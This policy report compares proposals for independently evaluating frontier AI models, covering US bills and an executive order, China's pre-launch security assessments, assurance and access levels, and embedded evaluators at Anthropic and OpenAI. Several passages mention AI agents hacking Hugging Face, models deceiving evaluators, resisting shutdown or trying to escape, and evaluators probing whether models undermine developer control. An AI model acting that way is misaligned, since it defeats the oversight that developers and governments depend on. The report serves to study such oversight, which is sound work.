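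Outside assessors have a smaller role. The programme must arrange "classified, independent third-party assessments" and blind evaluations only "to the extent feasible", so the Secretary could go ahead without them if too few specialists had security clearance. The bill does not set a standard of independence or specify who would choose and pay the assessors. The department is independent of the developers, so its tests would still count as third-party evaluation. But because the testing is classified, customers and foreign governments might learn little more than that a developer had taken part.

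Developers would have to participate and, on request, hand over materials that could include code, training data and model weights. No developer could deploy a covered system without meeting these duties. "Deploy" means giving anyone outside the company access, whether by selling the system or publishing its weights. The fine for violating either the duties or the deployment ban would be at least $1 million a day, with no maximum.

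The bill makes cooperation with testing a condition of market access, but it does not require a model to pass any test and leaves the decision about risk with the developer. If the department reported that a model could help to shut down a power grid, a developer that had cooperated could still release it. The bill sets no deadline for the tests and does not clearly require the department to finish them before release.

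The bill's ban applies only to release, but its duty to participate can also cover internal models. That duty applies to anyone who develops a covered system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", including a company that has only taken steps to start a training run. The department could therefore ask for an unreleased model's weights, and a company that refused would face the daily fine. The company might argue that a model it never sells is not for use in commerce, but that argument looks weak if the model writes the software that the company sells.

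The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. In the first year, the Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including options for licensing and for monitoring the use of AI hardware and cloud computing. The sponsors seem to want evidence before deciding whether the government should be able to refuse a release.

In a September 2026 letter, Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote, citing recent hacks by AI agents and arguing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and House Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that the House would not act on AI before a recess that ran past the November election. Hawley also lacks support from the White House and much of his own party, according to Roll Call's *Senators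 debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

Senate negotiators were meanwhile discussing a draft that would add the missing power to refuse release. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that developers would have a "duty of care" to design products to prevent catastrophic risks, and that the government could block the release of certain models, with the federal courts involved. The developer would get a hearing before an independent judge, but the judge would need technical evidence, which a programme like Hawley and Blumenthal's could supply.

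### Federal testing in 2026

The existing testing dates from 2024, when the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. On 5 May 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The two older agreements continued in renegotiated form, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). All five companies entered their agreements voluntarily. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

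Trump added a second voluntary arrangement on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). A developer may ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model", a label based on its hacking abilities. If it is, the developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order rests on the President's authority over federal agencies. It directs officials to design the voluntary framework but places no duty on developers, and it expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance before release.

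The order is weaker than the one Trump had planned to sign on 21 May. He postponed that signing, reportedly after calls from the former White House AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). The May draft allowed up to 90 days of access, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to an analysis by the consultancy BGR (*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). If thorough testing takes several weeks, as UK AISI estimated, 30 days might be enough to find a problem but would leave little time to fix it and test again.

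The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, using a classified benchmarking process that it helps to develop. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the agency both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside expert to catch its mistakes. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as third-party assessors. These centres take no money from developers and already have secure facilities. However, they depend on the Defense Department, and in June Trump directed the national-security agencies to get the most advanced models to their own staff. The centres could therefore be independent of developers but still work for a customer that wants the models quickly.

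Outsiders cannot judge how well any of this works because the White House completed the framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short. The current definition would exclude a model that could help with a biological weapon but had ordinary hacking skills. The order itself sets no penalty for refusing to take part, though the administration has other ways to put pressure on developers, and in June it made Anthropic suspend access to one frontier model.

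The Commerce Department's centre has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. The centre continues its technical work, and in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST asked for public comments on a CAISSI draft about measuring how much an AI system helps people do things they otherwise could not. Good measurement methods would be useful under any of these proposals, but a centre that reports to the White House could find it harder to publish an unwelcome result about a company the President favours.

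| | Moratorium bill | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Executive Order 14409 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status | Bill | Bill | In force, voluntary for developers |
| Who reviews models | Federal government, agency not named | Department of Energy, with outside assessors where feasible | Federal government; the NSA decides which models are covered |
| Models covered | "Artificial intelligence products" | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Advanced hacking abilities, threshold classified |
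| What the government withholds | Construction of all AI data centres, until Congress legislates | Permission to release, until the developer cooperates | Nothing |
| Must the model pass? | Yes, under the later law | No | No |

### What local voters decided

While Congress debated, local voters used their existing power over siting. In November 2026 they sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). They complained about electricity bills, water and pollution.

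The movement had been growing since at least the spring. When Sanders announced his bill, at least 12 states and several municipalities had similar proposals, according to *Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez Introduce Federal AI Data Center Moratorium Bill*. Local refusals could give supporters of evaluation some leverage, because a developer that struggles to find sites may offer more to get one. But a town that rejects a data centre over its water supply will not necessarily change its mind if the developer offers a safer model. Paying for a new power line would be more likely to win its approval. The moratorium bill treats local approval and model safety separately, giving communities a veto over the data centre and the federal government a veto over the AI product.

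### Could a county or a state judge a model?

A county has only the powers its state gives it, and it normally uses its planning power to protect people who live near a site. Noise and water use clearly fall within that purpose. But a model that can hack hospitals endangers local residents about as much whether the data centre is in their county or a thousand miles away. If a planning board demanded a model evaluation, a court could reasonably conclude that the board was trying to regulate software through a building permit.

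In 2025 California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but does not require independent evaluation. A state could require independent evaluation for models that companies offer to its residents, or as a condition for new data centres, but Congress could override either rule.

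A dispute over nuclear power suggests where the limit might lie. California had banned new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld the ban because California's reasons were economic. It said the state could not have imposed the ban for reasons of radiation safety, which Congress had reserved for federal regulators.

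Congress has not reserved AI safety for the federal government as it did reactor safety, so states have more freedom to act. The Senate negotiators' draft might change that, because it would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Depending on the wording, counties might still be able to reject a data centre because of its water use, but not because of the AI models inside it.

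The usual argument for such federal pre-emption is that developers should not face fifty different sets of rules. This argument is fairly strong for evaluation, because few people can test a frontier model and fifty separate examinations would waste their time. But if Congress overrode state laws and left federal testing voluntary, no government in the country could require an evaluation. Neither bill contains a clause that overrides state law, and the moratorium bill would protect local control over construction.

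For a county, technical expertise is a harder problem than the law. Its planners can hire an engineer to check a noise survey, but they could not supply the specialists and computing power that a model evaluation needs. They could not rely on the federal tests either, because the benchmark is classified. The most a county could sensibly ask for is a certificate that the developer takes part in a federal programme. A large state could build its own institute, but it would compete with CAISSI, the NSA and the companies for the same few specialists.

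### Building abroad and competition with China

If Americans make construction too difficult, developers can build in other countries. Trump made this argument in a September social-media post that Solender links to, writing that Google wanted to build a massive plant in Finland because it found permits too hard to get in the United States. Trump was complaining about ordinary permits, and a complete halt would push far more construction abroad.

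The moratorium bill addresses this by requiring the Commerce Secretary to ban exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. To receive the hardware, Finland would need laws comparable to those that would end the American moratorium, which cover everything from product approval to the sharing of AI wealth. The EU's AI Act would probably not be enough, because it does not require approval before release. If the ban worked, it would stop developers from avoiding the moratorium by building abroad, but it would also cause a dispute with nearly every American ally and give those allies a strong reason to buy or develop other chips.

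The Hawley–Blumenthal bill largely avoids this problem because its duties depend on the size of the training run and on use in American commerce. A developer that trained a model in Finland and sold it in Texas would still have to take part. To avoid those duties, it would have to give up its American customers, a much greater sacrifice than moving a data centre.

Opponents in Washington argue most strongly that regulation would let China catch up. Johnson told CNN that Congress should "not smother American innovation", and Trump claimed that China's president had promised not to impede AI. This is a serious objection to the moratorium, which would stop the growth of American computing power while Chinese companies kept building with their own chips. The bill's findings quote Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in support of slowing down, but both made their support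 conditional on other countries slowing down too. Sanders's bill would start the halt without waiting for other countries. Its supporters can reply that a lead in a technology nobody can control is worth little, but that does not explain why China would stop too.

The objection is much weaker against compulsory evaluation. Five leading companies have already agreed to federal tests and have kept releasing models. Hawley and Blumenthal treat testing as part of the contest, since the programme would look for ways a foreign adversary could turn a model into a weapon. Handing over weights does create a new risk, because a Chinese intelligence service that broke into the department's computers could steal several companies' models at once. The sponsors would need to address that with very good security or tests that leave the weights on the developer's machines. As for Trump's claim about China,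 many Chinese developers have since 2023 had to undergo a government security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public.

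## China: security assessment before a public launch

Since August 2023, companies that want to offer a chatbot or similar service to the Chinese public have had to assess its safety and file it with the government. This condition of market access is legally binding and in practice applies before launch, whereas the EU's power to restrict a model applies after release. By the end of October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 services. The assessment mostly examines whether a model produces content that is illegal or politically unacceptable in China, and does little to measure whether the model could carry out a cyberattack or escape its developer's control.

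### Which services must file

The security assessment requirement comes from the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), issued by seven government bodies and available in English in the AGORA archive. The Measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, including those provided through a programming interface (API). Only services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" need a security assessment and a filing. A general chatbot clearly qualifies because it can discuss politics with millions of people.

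That phrase predates the chatbots. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a survey of China's AI rules for the law firm Han Kun, lists the same test under the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms and the 2023 rules on synthetic media. The government therefore took a system it had built to supervise online information and extended it to AI models, which helps explain why the assessment concentrates on content.

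The Measures do not apply to companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. The gap Kwon and Casper describe for internal models is therefore an explicit exemption in China. A developer could train a very capable model in a Chinese data centre and let its own engineers use it for a year without filing anything.

### From self-assessment to filing number

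The provider first assesses its own service or hires a third party to do so. It then applies through the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and the national office completes the filing. Officials can require the provider to explain where its training data came from, how its staff labelled the data and how the algorithm works. The provider must also give them technical help. Officials also test the model with their own questions, which they do not publish.

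If the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) accepts the filing, the service receives a number. An application that only calls a model someone else has filed can register with the local office instead, which is a lighter procedure. In both cases the provider must display the model's name and number prominently or on the product's details page, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), the latest of its regular notices on filings.

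In practice, filing works much like a licence, although the Measures do not state outright that it must come before launch. Apple, for example, could not bring its AI features to Chinese iPhones until it had completed the process. The Measures set no deadline for a decision and list no grounds for refusal, so an applicant cannot easily predict how long it will wait or challenge an official who keeps asking for changes. City officials in Beijing have tried to speed up the process with one-on-one guidance, and they say the average wait has fallen to two months (gmt8press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026).

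### The tests and the pass marks

The technical requirements are in the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard numbered GB/T 45654-2025 that took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard is recommended, not compulsory, but it is meant to support filing, so applicants have strong reason to follow it. It lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "socialist core values", discrimination, commercial violations, violations of other people's rights, and answers too inaccurate or unhelpful for sensitive uses such as medicine.

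The assessor builds a bank of questions covering all 31 risks, draws a sample, and has people and software separately judge the model's answers. Two further banks test whether the model refuses the questions it should and answers the ones it should.

| What the assessor checks | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample | Result needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training data, by hand | – | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
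| Training data, by software | – | 10% of each type | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 2,000 | 1,000 judged by hand and 1,000 by software | 90% acceptable in each |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The 90% pass mark for answers is in the main body of the standard. The bank sizes, the samples and the other figures in the table come from an appendix of reference methods, so assessors have more freedom to depart from them. The main body also requires providers to reject any training data source if more than 5% of a sample contains illegal or "unhealthy" information.

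The 90% mark applies to what the model itself produces, before any filter removes a bad answer. That is stricter than testing the finished chatbot, where a list of banned words could hide a badly trained model. But the mark is an average over all the risks, so a model could do badly on one risk and still pass. For some risks, such as endangering another person's health, the question bank needs only 20 questions. If the bank has 2,000 questions, a sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of those 20, and a model that failed all ten would lose only one percentage point.

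An average of this kind is reasonable for clumsy or biased answers, which each do limited harm. It is poorly suited to rare and severe dangers, because one working set of instructions for a biological weapon matters more than 99 harmless answers.

### Political content and dangerous capabilities

The first group of risks includes inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image and encouraging separatism, as well as terrorism, violence, pornography and false information. The standard sets a minimum of 50 questions for each of the eight risks in this group, so this group accounts for at least a fifth of a 2,000-question bank.

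A provider cannot pass the assessment with a model that refuses all political questions. The set of questions the model should answer must include some on China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those sampled. The provider therefore has to train the model to discuss these subjects in a way the authorities accept, which is harder than training it to refuse.

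The 31 risks do not explicitly include a model's ability to hack computers, design weapons, deceive evaluators or resist shutdown. An assessor could still mark down an answer that explained how to make a bomb, because it might endanger national security or someone's health. But the assessment tests safeguards more than capabilities, so a model that knew how to make a bomb but refused to explain would pass.

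The methods have the same limit, because the assessor asks questions and judges the replies but does not set the model practical tasks, which UK AISI does. A question bank would probably not have revealed that OpenAI's agents could break into Hugging Face. The standard does require providers to check regularly for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour), watch for malicious inputs, and separate the computers used for training from those that serve customers. These measures protect the service from outsiders and accidents, but they do not show whether the model itself would try to escape.

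### The record so far

Filings and registrations have risen quickly. *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (MLex, 2026) reports 748 filed services and 435 registered applications at the end of 2025. Ten months later, the Cyberspace Administration of China counted 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications. In September and October, it added 133 filings and the local offices added 224 registrations.

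China has shown that a government can require a large number of AI services to pass through an assessment before launch. This is possible partly because the provider or its contractor does most of the work, the questions are short, and software marks many of the answers. China could not assess as many services if each one needed several weeks of attention from specialists in hacking or biology. But a rule limited to frontier models would require far fewer assessments, because only a few companies make such models.

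The wait has not stopped Chinese developers from producing strong models. DeepSeek and Moonshot both released models with about a trillion parameters in the first half of 2026, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*. This is some evidence against the fear that any check before launch will cripple an industry. It is weaker evidence against Jonathan Reynolds's worry that developers would abandon Britain, because Chinese companies depend on their home market more than American companies depend on Britain's.

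It is harder to tell whether the system makes services safer. The CAC publishes the filings it accepts, but not how many it rejects or what its tests find. The law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) reports that in the first phase of a 2026 enforcement campaign the authorities dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information. The number of products is several times the number of services and applications that had ever filed or registered. Some of the products may have broken other rules, but the figure suggests that a large part of the market either avoids the procedure or violates its requirements afterwards.

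Updates are another weak point. Under the standard, providers are supposed to repeat the assessment in-house after an important change to the model. In September and October the CAC recorded a change to only one of more than 1,100 existing filings. Developers surely altered far more models in that time, so the government probably does not re-examine most new versions, and a filing seems to show only that some version of a service was once acceptable.

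### How independent are the assessors?

A provider that assesses its own service is not a third party, and it also writes the test questions. The standard suggests that developers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again, which is sensible in training. But if the final assessment reuses those questions, a good score may show only that the model has learned them. A hired assessor would be more independent, but the provider still chooses and pays it.

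Real outside scrutiny comes from the CAC, which no developer controls and whose secret questions are harder to prepare for. But the CAC also has interests other than safety. It is an office of the Communist Party, and on political questions it judges whether a model's answers suit the government it belongs to. A city like Beijing, which offers applicants personal guidance and takes pride in having the most filed models, also has a reason to help them pass.

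Companies including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax also helped draft the standard, alongside universities and state bodies. These companies know better than most officials what a test can measure, but they also had an interest in pass marks they could reach. The standard's translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubt that its stricter measures can be enforced, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

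### Foreign services

The Measures also cover services provided from abroad. If such a service breaks the rules, the CAC can have other agencies take "technical measures" against it, which in practice means blocking it. The lighter registration procedure is only for applications that call a filed model, so an application in China that relied on an unfiled foreign model could not use it.

Apple obtained approval for Apple Intelligence in July 2026 by completing a filing and working with Chinese companies. The approval followed what Li (2026), in *Apple Intelligence edges closer to China with Alibaba Qwen integration*, calls a prolonged delay. Tate (2026), in *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*, reported that Apple would work with Alibaba and Baidu. In October, the telecoms ministry's licence record for a new iPhone listed filing numbers for Apple Intelligence and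 two Alibaba models, according to China Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026). Apple's filing number appears to include the date 16 June 2025. If the application began then, approval took about 13 months, far longer than Beijing's average.

The approval was also narrow. Apple planned to start with translation, writing tools and image editing, but not its AI assistant, Siri. A headline on Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) shows that by 9 November Apple had completed a further filing to cover tablets and laptops. A foreign company can evidently pass, but Apple's case reveals little about how the CAC would treat an American frontier model offered without a Chinese partner. Apple also had unusually strong reasons to persist, since it was already selling the phones.

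### Models released as open weights

The Measures regulate services and do not mention the publication of model weights. The standard defines a provider as someone who offers a service through an interactive or programmable interface or by similar means. A developer that only uploads its weights for download therefore seems to fall outside the filing duty, although a regulator could try to stretch "similar means" to cover it. Anyone who uses the weights to run a chatbot for the mainland public would have to file that service.

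This leaves the government with little control over some of China's most influential models. TMTPost quotes an official figure of more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese models worldwide. Developers often run a public chatbot on the same model they release. Because the 90% mark applies to unfiltered answers, some of the training that helped the chatbot pass may carry over into the published weights. But a user with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing. The Measures also don't cover users abroad, so a customer country cannot rely on a Chinese filing as evidence that a downloaded model is safe.

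### New rules and a planned law

In 2026 the government added requirements for AI companions and other services that imitate human interaction. gmt8press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026) reports that providers must set security requirements for each stage from deployment through upgrades to the end of the service. These rules became law in July, but they cover only one kind of product and still start at deployment, so they do not apply to a model in training.

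China has no single national AI law, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), but a broader law may follow. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, promised faster work on a comprehensive law. Wang also announced safety standards and ethical guidelines for the whole life cycle of AI systems. The justice minister had spoken in March of speeding up AI legislation, and the planning agency had done so in July. None of these statements included a date for a bill.

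Life-cycle standards could end the exemption for internal models. The business journalist 周 (2026), in *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？*, reports that Wang wants safety built into research and development as well as use, and wants companies to disclose risks and report incidents and vulnerabilities on their own initiative. If the standards made developers test dangerous capabilities during training, China would ask for evidence that its filing system now largely leaves out. Wang did not mention such tests or say whether the standards would be compulsory.

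Other parts of the plan would make compliance easier. Wang promised transition periods, regular reviews of the rules, "sandboxes" where companies can try products under supervision, and recognition of one regulator's findings by others. The agency also wants to develop assessment, consulting and certification services to help companies meet their duties at lower cost. That could give China more outside evaluators, but the same firm could advise a developer on how to pass and then certify that it has, unless the law separates advising from certifying.

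## What outside evaluators need: access, independence and levels of assurance

The term "evaluation" covers both a Chinese company marking its own chatbot against a question bank and a British institute spending weeks trying to get a model to break into a computer. A government that relies on an evaluation to approve a data centre or admit a model to its market therefore needs to know how much the evaluator saw and whether the developer could have hidden something important. Researchers have proposed scales for describing this. There has also been some practical evidence since October 2026, because Anthropic and then OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work in their offices.

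### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues rank audits of AI companies on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, the auditor depends less on the company's unverified claims.

| Level | What the auditor examines | What the auditor still takes on trust | Feasible now? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Mainly one system and its properties | Much of the information the company supplies | Yes, as the best of current practice |
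| AAL-2 | The system and the risks of the company as a whole, with more non-public information | Some of the company's statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, procedures and risks | Few assumptions, though serious deception remains possible | No |
| AAL-4 | The same range | Nothing that could conceal serious deception | No |

After an AAL-1 audit, the auditor might report that the version of a chatbot the company supplied resisted most attempts to get dangerous instructions out of it, but could say little about whether the company was using a stronger model internally. Most outside assessments today rely on public information and products, so they presumably fall short of even this level.

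At higher levels of assurance, the auditor would interview staff and see more of the model's internals, the training process, governance records and how the company allocates its computing power. Computing records are useful because a large training run is hard to leave out of them. If they showed that a quarter of a company's chips had been used for a month on a project nobody had mentioned, the auditor would know to ask about that project.

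A government that distrusts a developer would want AAL-4, since at the lower levels a determined company might, for example, submit a weaker model for testing. But nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4, which would probably need technical proof of which model ran on which machine, so a law that demanded AAL-4 today would be impossible to obey. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and, soon, AAL-2 for the companies closest to the state of the art.

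They want an audit at any level to list the conditions under which its findings hold, and the findings to lapse when one of those conditions fails. A company can change its model or the software around it so quickly that a correct conclusion becomes misleading within days or weeks. Auditors would periodically examine things that change slowly, such as safety culture, return after a major release or a serious incident, and use software to monitor whatever changes daily. A building permit lasts for decades, so a site condition based on this approach would have to require a valid audit for as long as the data centre operates.

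### What the evaluator can see and do

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three Access Levels for evaluations under the EU's Code of Practice. These describe the access an evaluator gets and are separate from Assurance Levels, which describe how far others can rely on the result.

At Access Level 1 (AL1) the evaluator has "black-box" access, which means asking the model questions and reading its answers, and gets minimal information about how the company built it. At AL2 the evaluator also gets a limited view of the model's internals and substantial information about how the company built it. That view might include log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each possible next word. At AL3 the evaluator has "white-box" access to everything inside the model, can retrain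 it, and gets comprehensive information about its training and safeguards.

Charnock and colleagues think AL1 may be enough for a minor update, and AL2 for a model significantly more capable than the last. They suggest AL3 for a step change in capability, or when the decision to deploy depends on the results, as it would if a government made market access depend on what evaluators found. But they match AL1 to what the Code calls "best practice", and AL3 to the Code's most demanding standard, "more innovative" processes. A developer could therefore follow best practice and still give evaluators too little access for a government to base a refusal on their findings.

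The purpose of an assessment matters as well as the evaluators' access. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) distinguishes three purposes. In supplementation, outsiders simply add to the developer's own team. In a confirmation assessment, they check the developer's work. They might repeat its tests, review whether the tests measure the right thing, or check whether the results support the conclusion that the model is safe. In a robustness assessment, they choose their own methods and may attack the safeguards as a criminal would.

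Confirmation can catch mistakes, such as a scoring error or a result that changes when someone rewords a question. But outsiders who only repeat the developer's tests will miss dangers that the developer never thought to test for. A government worried about such oversights should ask for a robustness assessment by name, because "third-party assessment" could also mean confirmation alone.

### Testing a claim about biological weapons

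If a developer claims that its new model gives no serious help with making a biological weapon, the evaluator first has to define serious help. The Forum describes a "bottleneck assessment", in which experts identify the abilities necessary for such a weapon and check that the tests measure them. If the hard part is getting a laboratory procedure to work, evaluators could learn very little about the danger from a test of textbook microbiology, whether the model did well or badly.

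If the evaluator has AL1 access to the version that customers will use, and the model refuses to answer dangerous questions, the evaluator can report that the safeguards withstood those attempts, but not whether the model could answer without them. This supports a weaker claim than the developer's. Even without seeing the model's internals, the evaluator could learn much more from a version that does not refuse, or from the model's chain of thought, which may contain a correct method that the final answer leaves out.

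The number of attempts also matters. If the unrestricted model solves a critical problem once in every 100 tries, an evaluator who asks 50 times has a 60% chance of never seeing it succeed. With 500 tries, the chance of missing it falls below 1%. An evaluator with AL2 access could sometimes avoid the repetition, because for a question with a one-word answer they could read the 1% from the log-probabilities. AL2 would also give the evaluator more information about the developer's own tests, so they could concentrate on what the company had not tried.

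At AL3 the evaluator could retrain the model on specialised research, as a well-funded group with stolen weights could, and see whether the missing ability appears. If the company said it had removed dangerous material from the training data, the evaluator could check that too. If the retrained model still failed at the bottleneck, the evaluator could report with fair confidence that this version lacked the ability, and the conclusion would not depend on any safeguard.

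The evaluator might instead find that the model has the ability and only the safeguards block it. The developer's claim could still be true of the product, but it would depend on who inside the company can use the unrestricted version and how well the company protects the weights. Testing the model cannot settle those questions, so the government would need an audit of the company, at AAL-2 if possible. Even the best evaluator could not promise that the next version would be as safe, or that nobody would combine this one with specialised biology software to do what neither could do alone.

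### Amodei's plan for resident evaluators

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this immediately and called on governments to require it of other developers. Nolan (2026) reported the commitment the same day in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*.

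The plan was part of a broader proposal to slow the growth of AI capabilities, first through agreement among companies in democratic countries and then between governments. A company that promised to slow down could easily cheat, so Amodei saw the evaluators as the way to verify such promises. Anthropic already published long reports on its models, but Amodei admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Brittney Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, took this as an admission that a long report may be incomplete.

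The July hack of Hugging Face strengthened the case for evaluators working inside companies, because no test of a finished model could have caught it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring software covers every place where the model runs. Apollo was preparing to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the outcome, but an evaluator who sees only the model cannot check such procedures.

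The chief executives of two rival companies, OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk, at first responded favourably, according to Karpf (2026) in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. Altman promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic and OpenAI then made commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

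### What happened at Anthropic

METR's team started work inside Anthropic in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that the company was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting company Accenture.

METR published its first assessment under the arrangement on 5 November, examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, and they were awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had just called for a slowdown. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before.

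METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate concern and even a safety concern. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outside experts who saw it might have reached different conclusions.

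METR had negotiated the right to say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. This stops a company from quietly removing the basis for a conclusion, although readers still cannot judge what is missing. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, and publishing a redacted version. A government that makes evaluation a condition of site approval or market access could insist on receiving the full report, which newspapers and rival researchers cannot do.

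### OpenAI's narrower pilot

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine the company's control over them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success at tasks. Both are robustness assessments in the Forum's sense because the outside evaluators can run their own experiments.

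Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. This review is mostly confirmation. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. That work is closer to supplementation, and Mowshowitz (2026) compares it to contract work in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A law that required only "embedded evaluators" would treat all four the same.

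Several safety researchers told NPR that the pilot falls far short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so an employee who wanted to report a problem discreetly would probably not try.

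Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it by other means. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI may request redactions to protect confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI deserves credit for running the pilot voluntarily but has not kept Altman's promise. Both points seem right, since the pilot gives outsiders access to unreleased models and training records that almost no evaluator had a year ago, but OpenAI decided its scope and could change it next time.

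### Whether invited evaluators can be a check

Amodei compared the plan to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because bank supervisors have a regulator's legal powers, while Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company to be a meaningful check. Karpf accepts that competition encourages recklessness, but asks why the industry should regulate itself, particularly under a plan from the company that is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

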